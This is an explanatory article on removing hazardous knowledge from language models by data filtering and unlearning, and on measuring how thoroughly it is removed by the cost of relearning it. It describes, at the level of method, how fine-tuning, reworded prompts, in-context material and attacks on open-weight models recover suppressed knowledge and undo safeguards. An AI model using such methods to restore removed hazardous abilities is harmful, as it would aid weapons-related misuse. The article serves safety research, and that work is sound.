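# Measuring knowledge removal by the cost and time needed to relearn it

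## How knowledge is kept out of a language model or taken out of it

Relearning cost measures how thoroughly a developer has removed a subject from an AI model. It is the amount of some resource, such as computing power, training examples, money or time, needed to bring the model back to a stated level in that subject. It matters most for hazardous knowledge. Developers would like a general-purpose model to be good at biology and programming but poor at the few parts of them that would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. They can do this in two ways. Data filtering leaves documents or words on the chosen subject out of the model's initial training data. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. After either one, the model can still learn the missing subject, so it makes sense to ask how much work that would take.

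### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. The function's output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set by training. Even a modest model has billions of them. The weights that carry what a model knows about influenza also carry much of what it knows about other things, and they contain no list of facts from which an engineer could delete an entry. Most of the difficulty of unlearning comes from this overlap.

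Training starts with random weights and a large amount of text. For each token, the training program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight so that the loss falls slightly. It makes those adjustments and moves on to the next batch of text. Each round is called a step. Loss also serves as a test score. A model with a low average loss on medical articles has learned a good deal about medicine, or at least about how people write about it.

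Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the main experiments on filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, by the same procedure, on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions but refuses some of them. These refusals are the usual safeguard against misuse, but they do not remove the knowledge, so a user can still reach it by finding the right wording or fine-tuning the refusals away.

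### Filtering before training

Filtering and unlearning both start by separating the forget domain, which is the subject the developer wants gone, from the retain domain, which is everything the model should stay good at. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) defines filtering as effective to the extent that it lowers performance on the forget domain without lowering it on the retain domain. The same standard fits unlearning.

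The simplest filter removes whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checking and were kept. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to distinguish documents in the forget domain from ordinary biology. This classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the language model. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. This also removed a good deal of harmless science, which they accepted in order to miss less of the forget domain.

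Filtering whole documents is coarse, because a harmless page can contain a sentence or two of the forget domain, and discarding the page wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in the English pages it was trained on. They therefore used a classifier to label individual tokens, and tried two ways of handling those it flagged. In loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token, but the program leaves it out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. In removal, the program also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something from reading the flagged tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. In models with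 521 million weights, token filtering made medical text as hard to predict as document filtering did, with less damage to the models' knowledge of related biology.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering comes too late for a model that has already been trained. Ideally, the developer would retrain it from scratch without the forget data, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from that retrained one. Because retraining costs too much, practical methods approximate it by fine-tuning with a two-part loss, in which one part damages performance on forget-domain text and the other protects performance on the rest.

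The oldest way to remove knowledge from a language model is gradient ascent. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed reversing the sign of the training objective. The program computes the weight changes that would make the model better at predicting text from the forget domain, then applies the opposite changes. The loss can grow without limit, and nothing in the procedure protects other knowledge that depends on the same weights. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried gradient ascent along with variants that also protect the retain domain. When they tried to remove more than a small fraction of the data, the models that forgot well became unusable. One of them, when asked about a writer's plans, ended up repeating the word "running".

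Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts inside the model instead of on its predictions. Text passes through a stack of layers on its way from input to output, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose one layer and one random vector $u$, which they scale up by a constant $c$ and then hold fixed. They fine-tune the model to minimise, averaged over tokens,

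$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{forget}) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{retain}) - h_{\text{old}}(\text{retain}) \rVert^2$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the internal states of the original and the changed model, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. The first term drags the state on every forget-domain token towards the same meaningless point, so that later layers have little to work with, whatever the passage was about. The second holds the state on ordinary text (Wikipedia articles, in practice) where it was. The program needs to adjust only three layers.

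On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on a four-choice test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad examination in 57 subjects, fell by only one point, but the model also forgot introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found the same kind of damage more generally: harmless knowledge next to the forget domain suffers badly while scores on broad tests look stable. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) nonetheless still counts RMU among the most widely used methods.

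### Medicine, viral proteins and invented authors

Researchers rarely run these experiments on the hazardous knowledge that concerns them. A public test of how to make a weapon would give some help to people who want to make one, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, from questions that are close to hazardous knowledge but don't contain it. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. While writing them, the team set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about as well on this private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge.

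The multiple-choice format is a weaker point. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore also report results on the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could guess from the answers alone, and on a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Even without such shortcuts, the score measures knowledge and not the ability to do harm. Li and colleagues themselves point out that a model may know every fact on the test and be unable to put them together.

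Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring but could learn a measurable amount of medicine. Medicine is also closely related to biology, so any spillover from the removal would show in what the models know about biology. For *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on them. No web page mentions these people, so the experimenters know exactly where the model learned about them. They can also use little compute to produce a reference model (one to compare with the treated model) that was never trained on the authors in the forget set. With a real subject, this requires another pretraining run.

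Viral proteins are the test case closest to an actual safeguard, because the developers of some leading biological models already leave viral sequences out of their training data. Maiwald and colleagues work with protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of sentences. How far results on medicine or invented novelists apply to weapons is a matter of judgement. Results on invented novelists seem to merit the most caution, because a model learns about the novelists in a brief fine-tuning run rather than throughout pretraining.

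### What a low score leaves open

If a treated model scores 25% on WMDP, no better than guessing, it may have learned to refuse or evade the questions, it may still hold the knowledge in its weights in a form that no longer affects its output, or it may lack the knowledge. The score is the same in each case. Maini and colleagues raise the first case as a standing problem for the field, because if a model always abstains when asked about a person, nobody can tell from its answers whether the information is gone.

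*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* shows that models with similar scores after unlearning can differ widely in how much knowledge an attack recovers. On the biology questions, RMU reduced the score of the open model Llama-3-8B to 25.0%, and another method, simNPO, reduced it to 26.1%. Under adversarial attack, the RMU model's score rose only to 28.1%, while the simNPO model's rose to 60.1%. RMU's result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because it covers only the attacks in that test. Li and colleagues had looked for hidden knowledge by using a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's internal states, and it did barely better than chance. This rules out knowledge that is easy to read from those states, but not knowledge that a little fine-tuning would bring back. A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, concludes that no existing method reliably matches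 a model retrained without the data.

Even if knowledge is truly absent from a model, the model can still learn it. Fine-tuning works on treated weights much as it does on any others, and often it is not needed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it and did well. Circuit breaking, an unlearning technique that scrambles internal states somewhat as RMU does, blocked this kind of open-book answering. But neither it nor any other defence they tried worked when the researchers combined the passage with fine-tuning.

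### Who does the relearning

Most of this research is concerned with people who download a model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, and its developer can neither watch what people do with it nor recall the copies. Users can switch off filters that sit outside the model, so only safeguards in the weights count. Tamper resistance is how well those safeguards survive deliberate retraining. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defender can only hope to make the work laborious. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers is better placed, though some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers do some of the same retraining under supervision.

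An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, lets it search the web, run code or use other tools, and feeds the results back to it. Someone who builds an agent can supply the missing subject as a library or a search engine, without changing the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this adds much danger, since a person with a search engine could look things up without the model. This seems only half right, because a capable agent can read far more than a person and can act on what it finds. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues expect that a model ignorant of a field may search it badly too. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

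The agent can also do the relearning itself, even if nobody intends to restore the knowledge. When it lacks a fact during a long task, it looks the fact up, tries something, sees the result and tries again. This takes searches and trials, whereas the downloader needs computing and data. An agent can also make the downloader's work easier. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, warns that language models can help people strip the safeguards from open-weight biology models, which used to require someone who knew how to fine-tune one.

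## What relearning cost means

A developer who has filtered or unlearned a subject X could make three claims: that the model has no knowledge of X, that the system built around the model cannot do X, or that nobody can get the system to do X for less than some budget B. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence, and removing knowledge from a model supports only the third.

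The claim about knowledge concerns the weights, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give it a precise sense. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, and imagine that history had gone the other way, so that every training document gave the other year. If the weights after unlearning would have come out the same in both histories, apart from the randomness of training, they hold nothing about the answer. In symbols,

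$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, an early paper on making image classifiers forget, make a similar allowance: anyone can infer that a deleted photograph of a face probably shows two eyes.

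The claim about ability concerns what the whole system does in use, with whatever search engine, files or tools it has. It can be false even if the claim about knowledge is true, because a model with no trace of X in its weights may still be able to do X with a textbook chapter in its prompt. A model may also know the facts but lack the ability. The claim about cost differs from both because it lets the system learn, and it is meaningless until B has a number and a unit.

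### Why removal supports only a claim about cost

The argument has three premises: filtering and unlearning change the weights from which later learning starts, the system's learning procedures still work, and the knowledge still exists somewhere, so someone can supply or discover it. If all three are true, the system can acquire X, and the developer can only say what resources that would take. The developer can't claim without qualification that the system "cannot" acquire X, but the protection could still be strong, because the resources required, B, could exceed anyone's means.

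The premise about starting weights is hard to dispute, but removal may change less than the developer hopes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that harmless data and general features from pretraining can still support the task the developer wanted to remove.

The obvious objection to the premise about learning procedures is closed access, since outsiders cannot retrain a model if the company keeps its weights on its own servers and sells no fine-tuning. But a language model also learns, in a looser sense, from its prompt. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes relearning by fine-tuning from in-context relearning, in which the tester puts related material, such as a summary of a removed book, into the prompt. Outsiders can try that on any model they can prompt.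 Circuit breaking obstructed it in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but it is unclear how well developers can obstruct it in general. Golatkar and colleagues defined forgetting for an attacker who holds the weights partly because they could not tell how much an attacker might extract through inputs and outputs alone. Closed access also does not stop the company's own staff, thieves who copy the weights, or agents that the company allows to learn on the job. It does raise the relearning cost for everyone else, but it would do so even if nothing had been removed from the model.

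Some developers try to build models that break when retrained. This can work perfectly against one particular procedure, as a toy model from Rosati and colleagues shows. The model outputs $abx$, where the input $x$ is either $1$ or $-1$ and $a$ and $b$ are the only weights, so it always outputs zero when $a = 0$. Suppose an attacker wants the output to equal the input. From $a = 0$, $b = 1$, one step of gradient descent with step size 1 achieves this. From $a = 0$, $b = 0$, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. But a small random change to both weights will almost always allow learning to resume. Real models are much harder to analyse, but as a last resort an attacker can discard the weights and start from another model, so getting a capable system never costs more than building one by other means.

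The premise that the knowledge still exists fails in some cases. Deeb and Roger made a dataset of random names with random years of birth. If someone destroyed every copy of such a list, and the weights held no information about it, no amount of computing or experiment would do better than guessing. The relearning cost would be infinite, and "the system cannot come to know this" would be true without any budget attached. Some privacy cases come close to this, such as when a person asks a company to delete records that nobody else holds. By contrast, the documents on dangerous science that a filter leaves out are mostly still in libraries and on the web, and if they all vanished, an experimenter could still rediscover what they reported. The argument therefore holds for dangerous science, and if every cheaper source were gone, the relearning cost would be the cost of the experiments.

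### The hitting time

To put a number on the cost, Rosati and colleagues take a set of examples of the removed task and the model's average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on them. A learner $A$ is a complete training procedure. It specifies which weights may change, the rule for updating them, the size of the steps and the way of sampling examples. From the released weights $\theta$, the learner reaches weights $\theta_t$ after $t$ updates. The hitting time is the first update at which the expected loss falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

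$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The expectation averages over the learner's random choices. If the loss never gets down to the threshold, the hitting time is infinite. Since the attacker picks the learner, the hitting time for any single one gives little assurance, so Rosati and colleagues take the smallest value over a family $\mathfrak{A}$ of learners:

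$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

Another of their examples, a model with a single weight $a$, shows how much relearning cost depends on the family. The model starts at $a = 0$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and it has fully learned its task when $a = 1$, where the loss is zero. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each update, so it takes 19 updates to bring the loss from 0.5 to 0.01. With a step size of 0.5 it takes three, and with a step size of 1 it takes one. A tester who tried only the smallest step size would report a relearning cost of 19 updates for a model that an attacker could restore in one.

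A successful run shows only that the true relearning cost is no higher than what that run used. Proving that the cost is at least B requires showing that no learner in the family can succeed with less than B, and testing a few learners cannot show that.

The hitting time counts updates, but the same definition works for examples, dollars, days or an agent's steps. In each case a relearning cost has no clear meaning until the tester has stated:

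- **The starting weights**, in the form in which the attacker receives them. Rosati and colleagues show that it is possible to rewrite a model's weights so that every output stays the same but learning speeds up or slows down.
- **The recovery threshold.** *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measured relearning in epochs, which are full passes through the forgotten data. When its researchers tried the original model's loss as the threshold, most of the models recovered within one epoch, and the measure could not tell any two unlearning methods apart.
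- **The learner, or the family of learners**, with the data it may use and the effort it may spend looking for good settings.
- **The resource**, and what counts towards it. One update may process ten examples or ten thousand. Rosati and colleagues start counting updates only after any preparatory changes to the weights, so they ask anyone who wants a cost in computing to state the preparation separately.
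- **The permitted damage.** A learner that restores X but ruins the model's ability to write a coherent paragraph has not produced much of an assistant. The tester can require that scores on the retain domain fall by no more than a fixed amount.

### Savings, from syllables to neural networks

Psychologists met a similar problem in the nineteenth century. Someone who can no longer recite a poem may still learn it again faster than the first time, so something of it must have remained. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), turned the difference into a measure, now known as the savings score:

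$$Q = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the effort of first learning the material and $L_t$ is the effort of relearning it after a time $t$. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 5 minutes to relearn, the score is 0.75. Ebbinghaus tested himself on series of thirteen nonsense syllables. He learned them until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then relearned them after intervals of between 20 minutes and 31 days. He saved about half the original effort after an hour, about a third after a day, and about a fifth after a month.

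For an AI model, $L$ would be the cost of teaching X to a model that never had it, and $L_t$ the cost of teaching it to the treated model. A score of 1 means the removal achieved nothing. A score of 0 means the treated model has to learn X as if for the first time, and a tamper-resistant model could score below zero. Dividing by $L$ addresses Deeb and Roger's complaint that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline. The number of updates a model needs to recover does not, by itself, show whether the knowledge was there all along. Ebbinghaus had timed his own first learning, but for a language model the baseline has to come from a reference model that never saw the forget domain.

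The savings score has largely gone out of use in psychology, and Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, review the reasons. Two of them apply to AI models as well. Scores could be unreliable when the experimenter demanded a perfect recitation, so the choice of criterion matters. And researchers can compare the sizes of two scores only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Murre and Chessa defend the measure for cases where it does. If learning for a time $L$ at a rate $\nu$ builds a memory of strength $\nu L$, and a fraction $f$ of it survives, relearning has to supply the rest:

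$$\nu L = f\,\nu L + \nu L_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{L - L_t}{L} = f$$

The score then equals the surviving fraction, whatever the criterion.

Gradient descent does not proceed at a steady rate, so the result does not apply to it. In the one-weight model with a step size of 0.1, unlearning might move the weight only halfway back, from 1 to 0.5. Relearning to a loss of 0.01 then takes 12 updates, compared with 19 from zero, so the savings score is 37%. If the tester tightens the threshold to 0.001, the counts become 23 and 30, and the score drops to 23%. Starting from 0.5 saves seven updates in both cases, but the share of the total that this represents depends on the threshold.

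In machine learning, the idea came out of work on privacy. Golatkar and colleagues trained small image classifiers, some of them on the faces of ten celebrities, and tried to make them forget either a whole class of pictures or a hundred pictures from one class. One method raised the loss on the pictures to be forgotten, much as gradient ascent does in language models. When the target was a whole class, the classifier then got every one of those pictures wrong, as did a classifier that had never seen them. The researchers then retrained it on the forgotten pictures and counted the epochs until the loss reached a fixed threshold, which they called the relearn time. It reached the threshold very quickly, sooner than a classifier that had never seen the pictures, so they concluded that the method had removed very little information from the weights.

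Deeb and Roger trace the measure from there to language models through a second paper by Golatkar's group and one by Tarun and colleagues (2023). Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter answered questions about the books as well as the original model did. A recent version of the measure, from Tran and Woo's *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), is an integral that they approximate over a finite number of updates. It reflects both the model's current loss on the forgotten data and how hard that data is to relearn.

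Most of this work used relearning to detect leftover information. Deeb and Roger see another weakness in using relearning time for that purpose. Some safeguards deliberately slow down fine-tuning, so a model can relearn slowly even though no information has been removed from its weights. This matters less for measuring how much protection a safeguard gives, because a high retraining cost protects the model whatever causes it, as long as the cost stays high for every learner the attacker might use.

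### Knowing within a budget

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, builds a budget into the idea of knowledge itself. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the fact that a chess novice may have to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert takes in almost at once. Both may find the right move, at very different costs. Let $r$ be a system's state, including its weights and stored files, $q$ the required level of performance, and $p$ any help that comes with the task, such as a hint. The least work the system needs, if the help may be at most $\lambda$ symbols long, is

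$$w_r^{q}(\lambda) = \min\{\,\text{Work}(r, p) : |p| \le \lambda,\ \text{performance} \ge q\,\}$$

The system knows how to do the task, relative to a work budget $b$, if $w_r^{q}(\lambda) \le b$. Sunehag calls the performance a system can reach at each budget its "grasp", and calls success achieved merely by doing a lot of work "grind".

Whether a program "knows" something depends as much on how much help it may get as on how long it may run. Sunehag gives the example of a program that looks for a secret string of binary digits by testing candidates. For a string of 20 digits, it may need about a million tests. Each digit supplied halves the search, so a program given ten of the digits needs at most 1,024 tests.

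Whether a model knows something also depends on the system boundary, meaning what the evaluator counts as part of the system. A search result is outside help if the system is only the weights, but searching is part of the system's own work if the system is the whole program that runs the model. Two people who disagree about whether a model knows something may have drawn the boundary in different places. A claim that a system cannot do X therefore has to mean that it cannot do X with a particular amount of work, a particular amount of help and a particular set of parts.

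Sunehag treats learning, which changes the state $r$, as a task that itself takes work. Acquisition depth is the least work needed to get from a given starting state to one that meets a stated requirement, with outside help limited to little more than the shortest possible description of such a state. Relearning cost applies much the same idea to a treated model, though experimenters usually count something easier to measure than Sunehag's units of work. Sunehag notes that fine-tuning a pretrained model can take far less work than training one from scratch. This is a problem for data filtering, because the general competence that makes a model useful also makes it easier to teach the omitted subject.

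The effort needed to learn an ability is separate from the effort needed to use it. A manager may need many trials to find out which worker suits which job, but almost no effort to assign the jobs afterwards. A safeguard that makes an ability harder to learn may therefore make it no harder to use once learned.

### A search, an update and a year of experiments

Suppose a filtered model lacks a fact that any search engine returns. Its weights don't contain the knowledge, but an agent that runs the model and can search is still able to find the answer, at a relearning cost of one interaction step. Counting training updates would miss this cost, because the agent makes none. If the agent discards the answer when the task ends, it must search again next time. If it saves a note, the system's state has changed, and by Sunehag's definition the system has learned something, provided that reading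 the note takes less work than repeating the search. To raise the relearning cost, the developer would have to restrict the search tool, since changing the weights further would achieve little.

Now suppose the system has no search tool, but one training update would restore the fact. The system cannot produce the fact as released, but a claim that the fact is hard to relearn would be false. Fast relearning does not prove that the fact was still stored in the weights. The one-weight model recovers in one update even though it starts at zero and holds no information about the answer. For an isolated fact, relearning cost hardly matters, because whoever runs the update must already have the fact to put it in a training example. Relearning becomes dangerous when training on some material restores more than the material contains, such as the ability to answer new questions across the field. The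 test for recovery should therefore use questions that the training examples do not answer.

A fact that takes a year of experiments to establish is different from one that a filter removed, because nobody knows it yet and even a model trained on all the data lacks it. Once the result exists, a few examples might teach it to the model in very few updates. Getting the result still takes a year, and more computing may not shorten the parts of that year spent waiting for experiments to finish. Filtering could lengthen the work, because a model that lacks knowledge of the field may choose worse experiments and take two years instead of one. In that case, only the extra year should be attributed to the filter. Even this protection may not last, since the fact can be found with a search once any laboratory publishes it.

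## Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

The number of updates a model needs to relearn something should be compared with the number needed by a model that never learned it. Suppose a model that has unlearned Korean relearns it in 50 updates. If a model that had never seen Korean would need 5,000, the savings score is 0.99, and most of the knowledge probably stayed in the first model's weights. If the model that had never seen Korean would also need only 50, the score is zero. Korean is then easy for models of this kind to learn, and the first model may have kept none of its knowledge of the language.

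Knowledge is suppressed if the weights still hold it but it no longer shows in ordinary use, and absent if the weights do not hold it. Ordinary questions are a poor way to tell the two apart. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared a model trained without a certain set of facts with one that was taught the facts and then made to unlearn them. The second model's lower layers were frozen during unlearning, so whatever they held stayed in place. The two models answered questions about the facts equally rarely. Attempts to distinguish the models by their answers scored 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and paraphrasing the questions hardly helped.

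Relearning did separate them, because the suppressed model learned the facts much faster than the never-taught one. The suppressed model also gave the correct answers a far lower probability than the never-taught model did. This over-suppression was the only signal that identified every unlearned model in the study, so relearning speed alone is not a safe test either. Over-suppression is also hard to interpret. A model that reliably avoids the right answer must contain some information about which answer is right, but the unlearning may have put that information there, since gradient ascent trains on the text the developer wants removed.

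Researchers also disagree about when knowledge counts as erased. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. By this rule, RMU erases knowledge, and so does negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from its old answers on the forget domain. According to the paper, light fine-tuning can still bring some of the knowledge back. The rule makes sense for a model that nobody outside the company can retrain, but for an open-weight model it would count knowledge as erased even if anyone who downloaded the model might recover it.

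The rule also depends on which prompts the tester thought of. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on the removed subject more than tenfold.

### Facts the attacker never saw

Pretraining a reference model is expensive, so Deeb and Roger proposed a test in 2024 that doesn't need one. The test uses facts that are independent of each other. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

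The tester first makes the model unlearn a collection of such facts, then divides them at random into five groups of 157. The tester retrains the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all, and tests it on the fifth. The retraining cannot have taught the model the facts in the fifth group, so if it now gets them right, they must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-choice questions, so that the model had to forget the fact and not just one wording of it.

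They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights and tried three ways of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain domain, and training on wrong answers. They limited the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain domain fell by no more than 5%. Their measure, the recovery rate, is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining}}$$

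For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. These facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general examination questions from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions that remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The rate slightly overstates recovery, because a model that only guesses still scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is about 83% of the original's lead over guessing. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge was still there. Knowledge of the historical dates came back even after Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on the retain domain fell to 25%.

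The test depends on the facts being independent, which Deeb and Roger checked with their list of random names and birth years. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, which is close to guessing. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, RMU still left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods brought it below 35%. That is about the rate expected from a model that knew nothing, if the original knew nearly all the answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. If so, experiments on facts taught by fine-tuning, such as those about the invented authors in *TOFU*, make unlearning look more effective than it is.

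Held-out facts that come back were still in the model, but those that don't may be there too, because an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on the others would not reach it. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this, a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. They are less optimistic about skills. Nobody can divide the ability to write computer code into pieces that reveal nothing about each other, so the test cannot show whether a model has lost that ability. This limitation matters because much of what worries developers is skill.

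### Models small enough to train twice

Later researchers got the missing reference model by using networks small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tried to make image classifiers forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection whose training set has 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They also trained a reference model without those 500.

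The researchers had to choose unusual aeroplanes because a classifier recognises a typical one whether or not that picture was in its training data. The reference model scores almost perfectly on typical pictures, so those pictures can't reveal whether another model has forgotten them. It got slightly under half of the unusual ones right. Several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked. The researchers then trained all the models a little more on the pictures they were supposed to remember, without showing them any of the 500. The reference model's score hardly moved, but models treated with circuit breaking or one of two other methods went from about 50% to nearly 100%.

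This is a very clear case of suppression, but only because there is a reference model to compare against. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the training, the reference model also improved a little on the remaining ones. Without that comparison, a tester would have attributed all of the unlearned model's improvement to hidden memory.

They found that the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning predicted how well it would resist relearning. Methods that barely moved the weights failed, while those that moved them far, for instance by adding random noise to all of them and then repairing the damage, resisted relearning much better. The most resistant models were also the least accurate on new pictures.

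Forgetting 500 pictures is a much better defined task than forgetting a subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came closer to the second, which matters more, using language models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. No real unlearning method can be expected to get this close, since this procedure directly copies the model that unlearning tries to imitate.

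Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 updates, about eight million tokens. They tried ten step sizes and, at each point in training, used the result from whichever step size had worked best for the attacker. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only one. The same thing happened with a larger model that had unlearned multiplication and division but not addition and subtraction. So two models can give practically the same outputs but need very different amounts of training to relearn, and questioning them would not reveal the difference.

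Examining a model's internal states might reveal suppressed knowledge without retraining. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proposes a measure of how coherent those states are when a model reads about a subject, which takes two passes through the model per question. In ten models from three families, the measure reliably distinguished Harry Potter, whom all the models knew, from the fictional writers in *TOFU*, whom none of them knew. That contrast is easier than the one a developer needs, between a subject the model has suppressed and one it never learned, and methods like RMU deliberately scramble the internal states. Deeb and Roger note that clever prompts can still extract knowledge from RMU models in which simple classifiers found little.

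### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model to match the English-only one, this time starting from random weights. It produced the same outputs as the formerly bilingual model but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the slow learning came from starting with random weights.

They turned this into a method using distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities given by another, the teacher. Developers already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. If the teacher is a model after unlearning, a student that starts with random weights can learn only what shows in the teacher's outputs. Knowledge that the teacher has suppressed completely does not reach the student. In the experiments, students distilled from unlearned teachers relearned much more slowly than the teachers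 did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher trained to be maximally uncertain about the forget domain still solved 1.3% of multiplication and division problems and 80% of addition and subtraction problems. A teacher unlearned with RMU solved 6.8% and 62%, respectively, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

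Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partly damaged copy of the teacher. If $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to wipe out and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the teacher, and with both at 1 it is a new network. The researchers then distil until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or until one pass through the pretraining data is over. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair more expensive, roughly in proportion for the language models. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% of the compute that the retraining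 would have taken, and someone had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of all of it.

The saving applies to a developer who has already trained a model and would otherwise retrain it from scratch. A developer who filters the data before the first run avoids the cost of retraining, though someone still has to sort the data.

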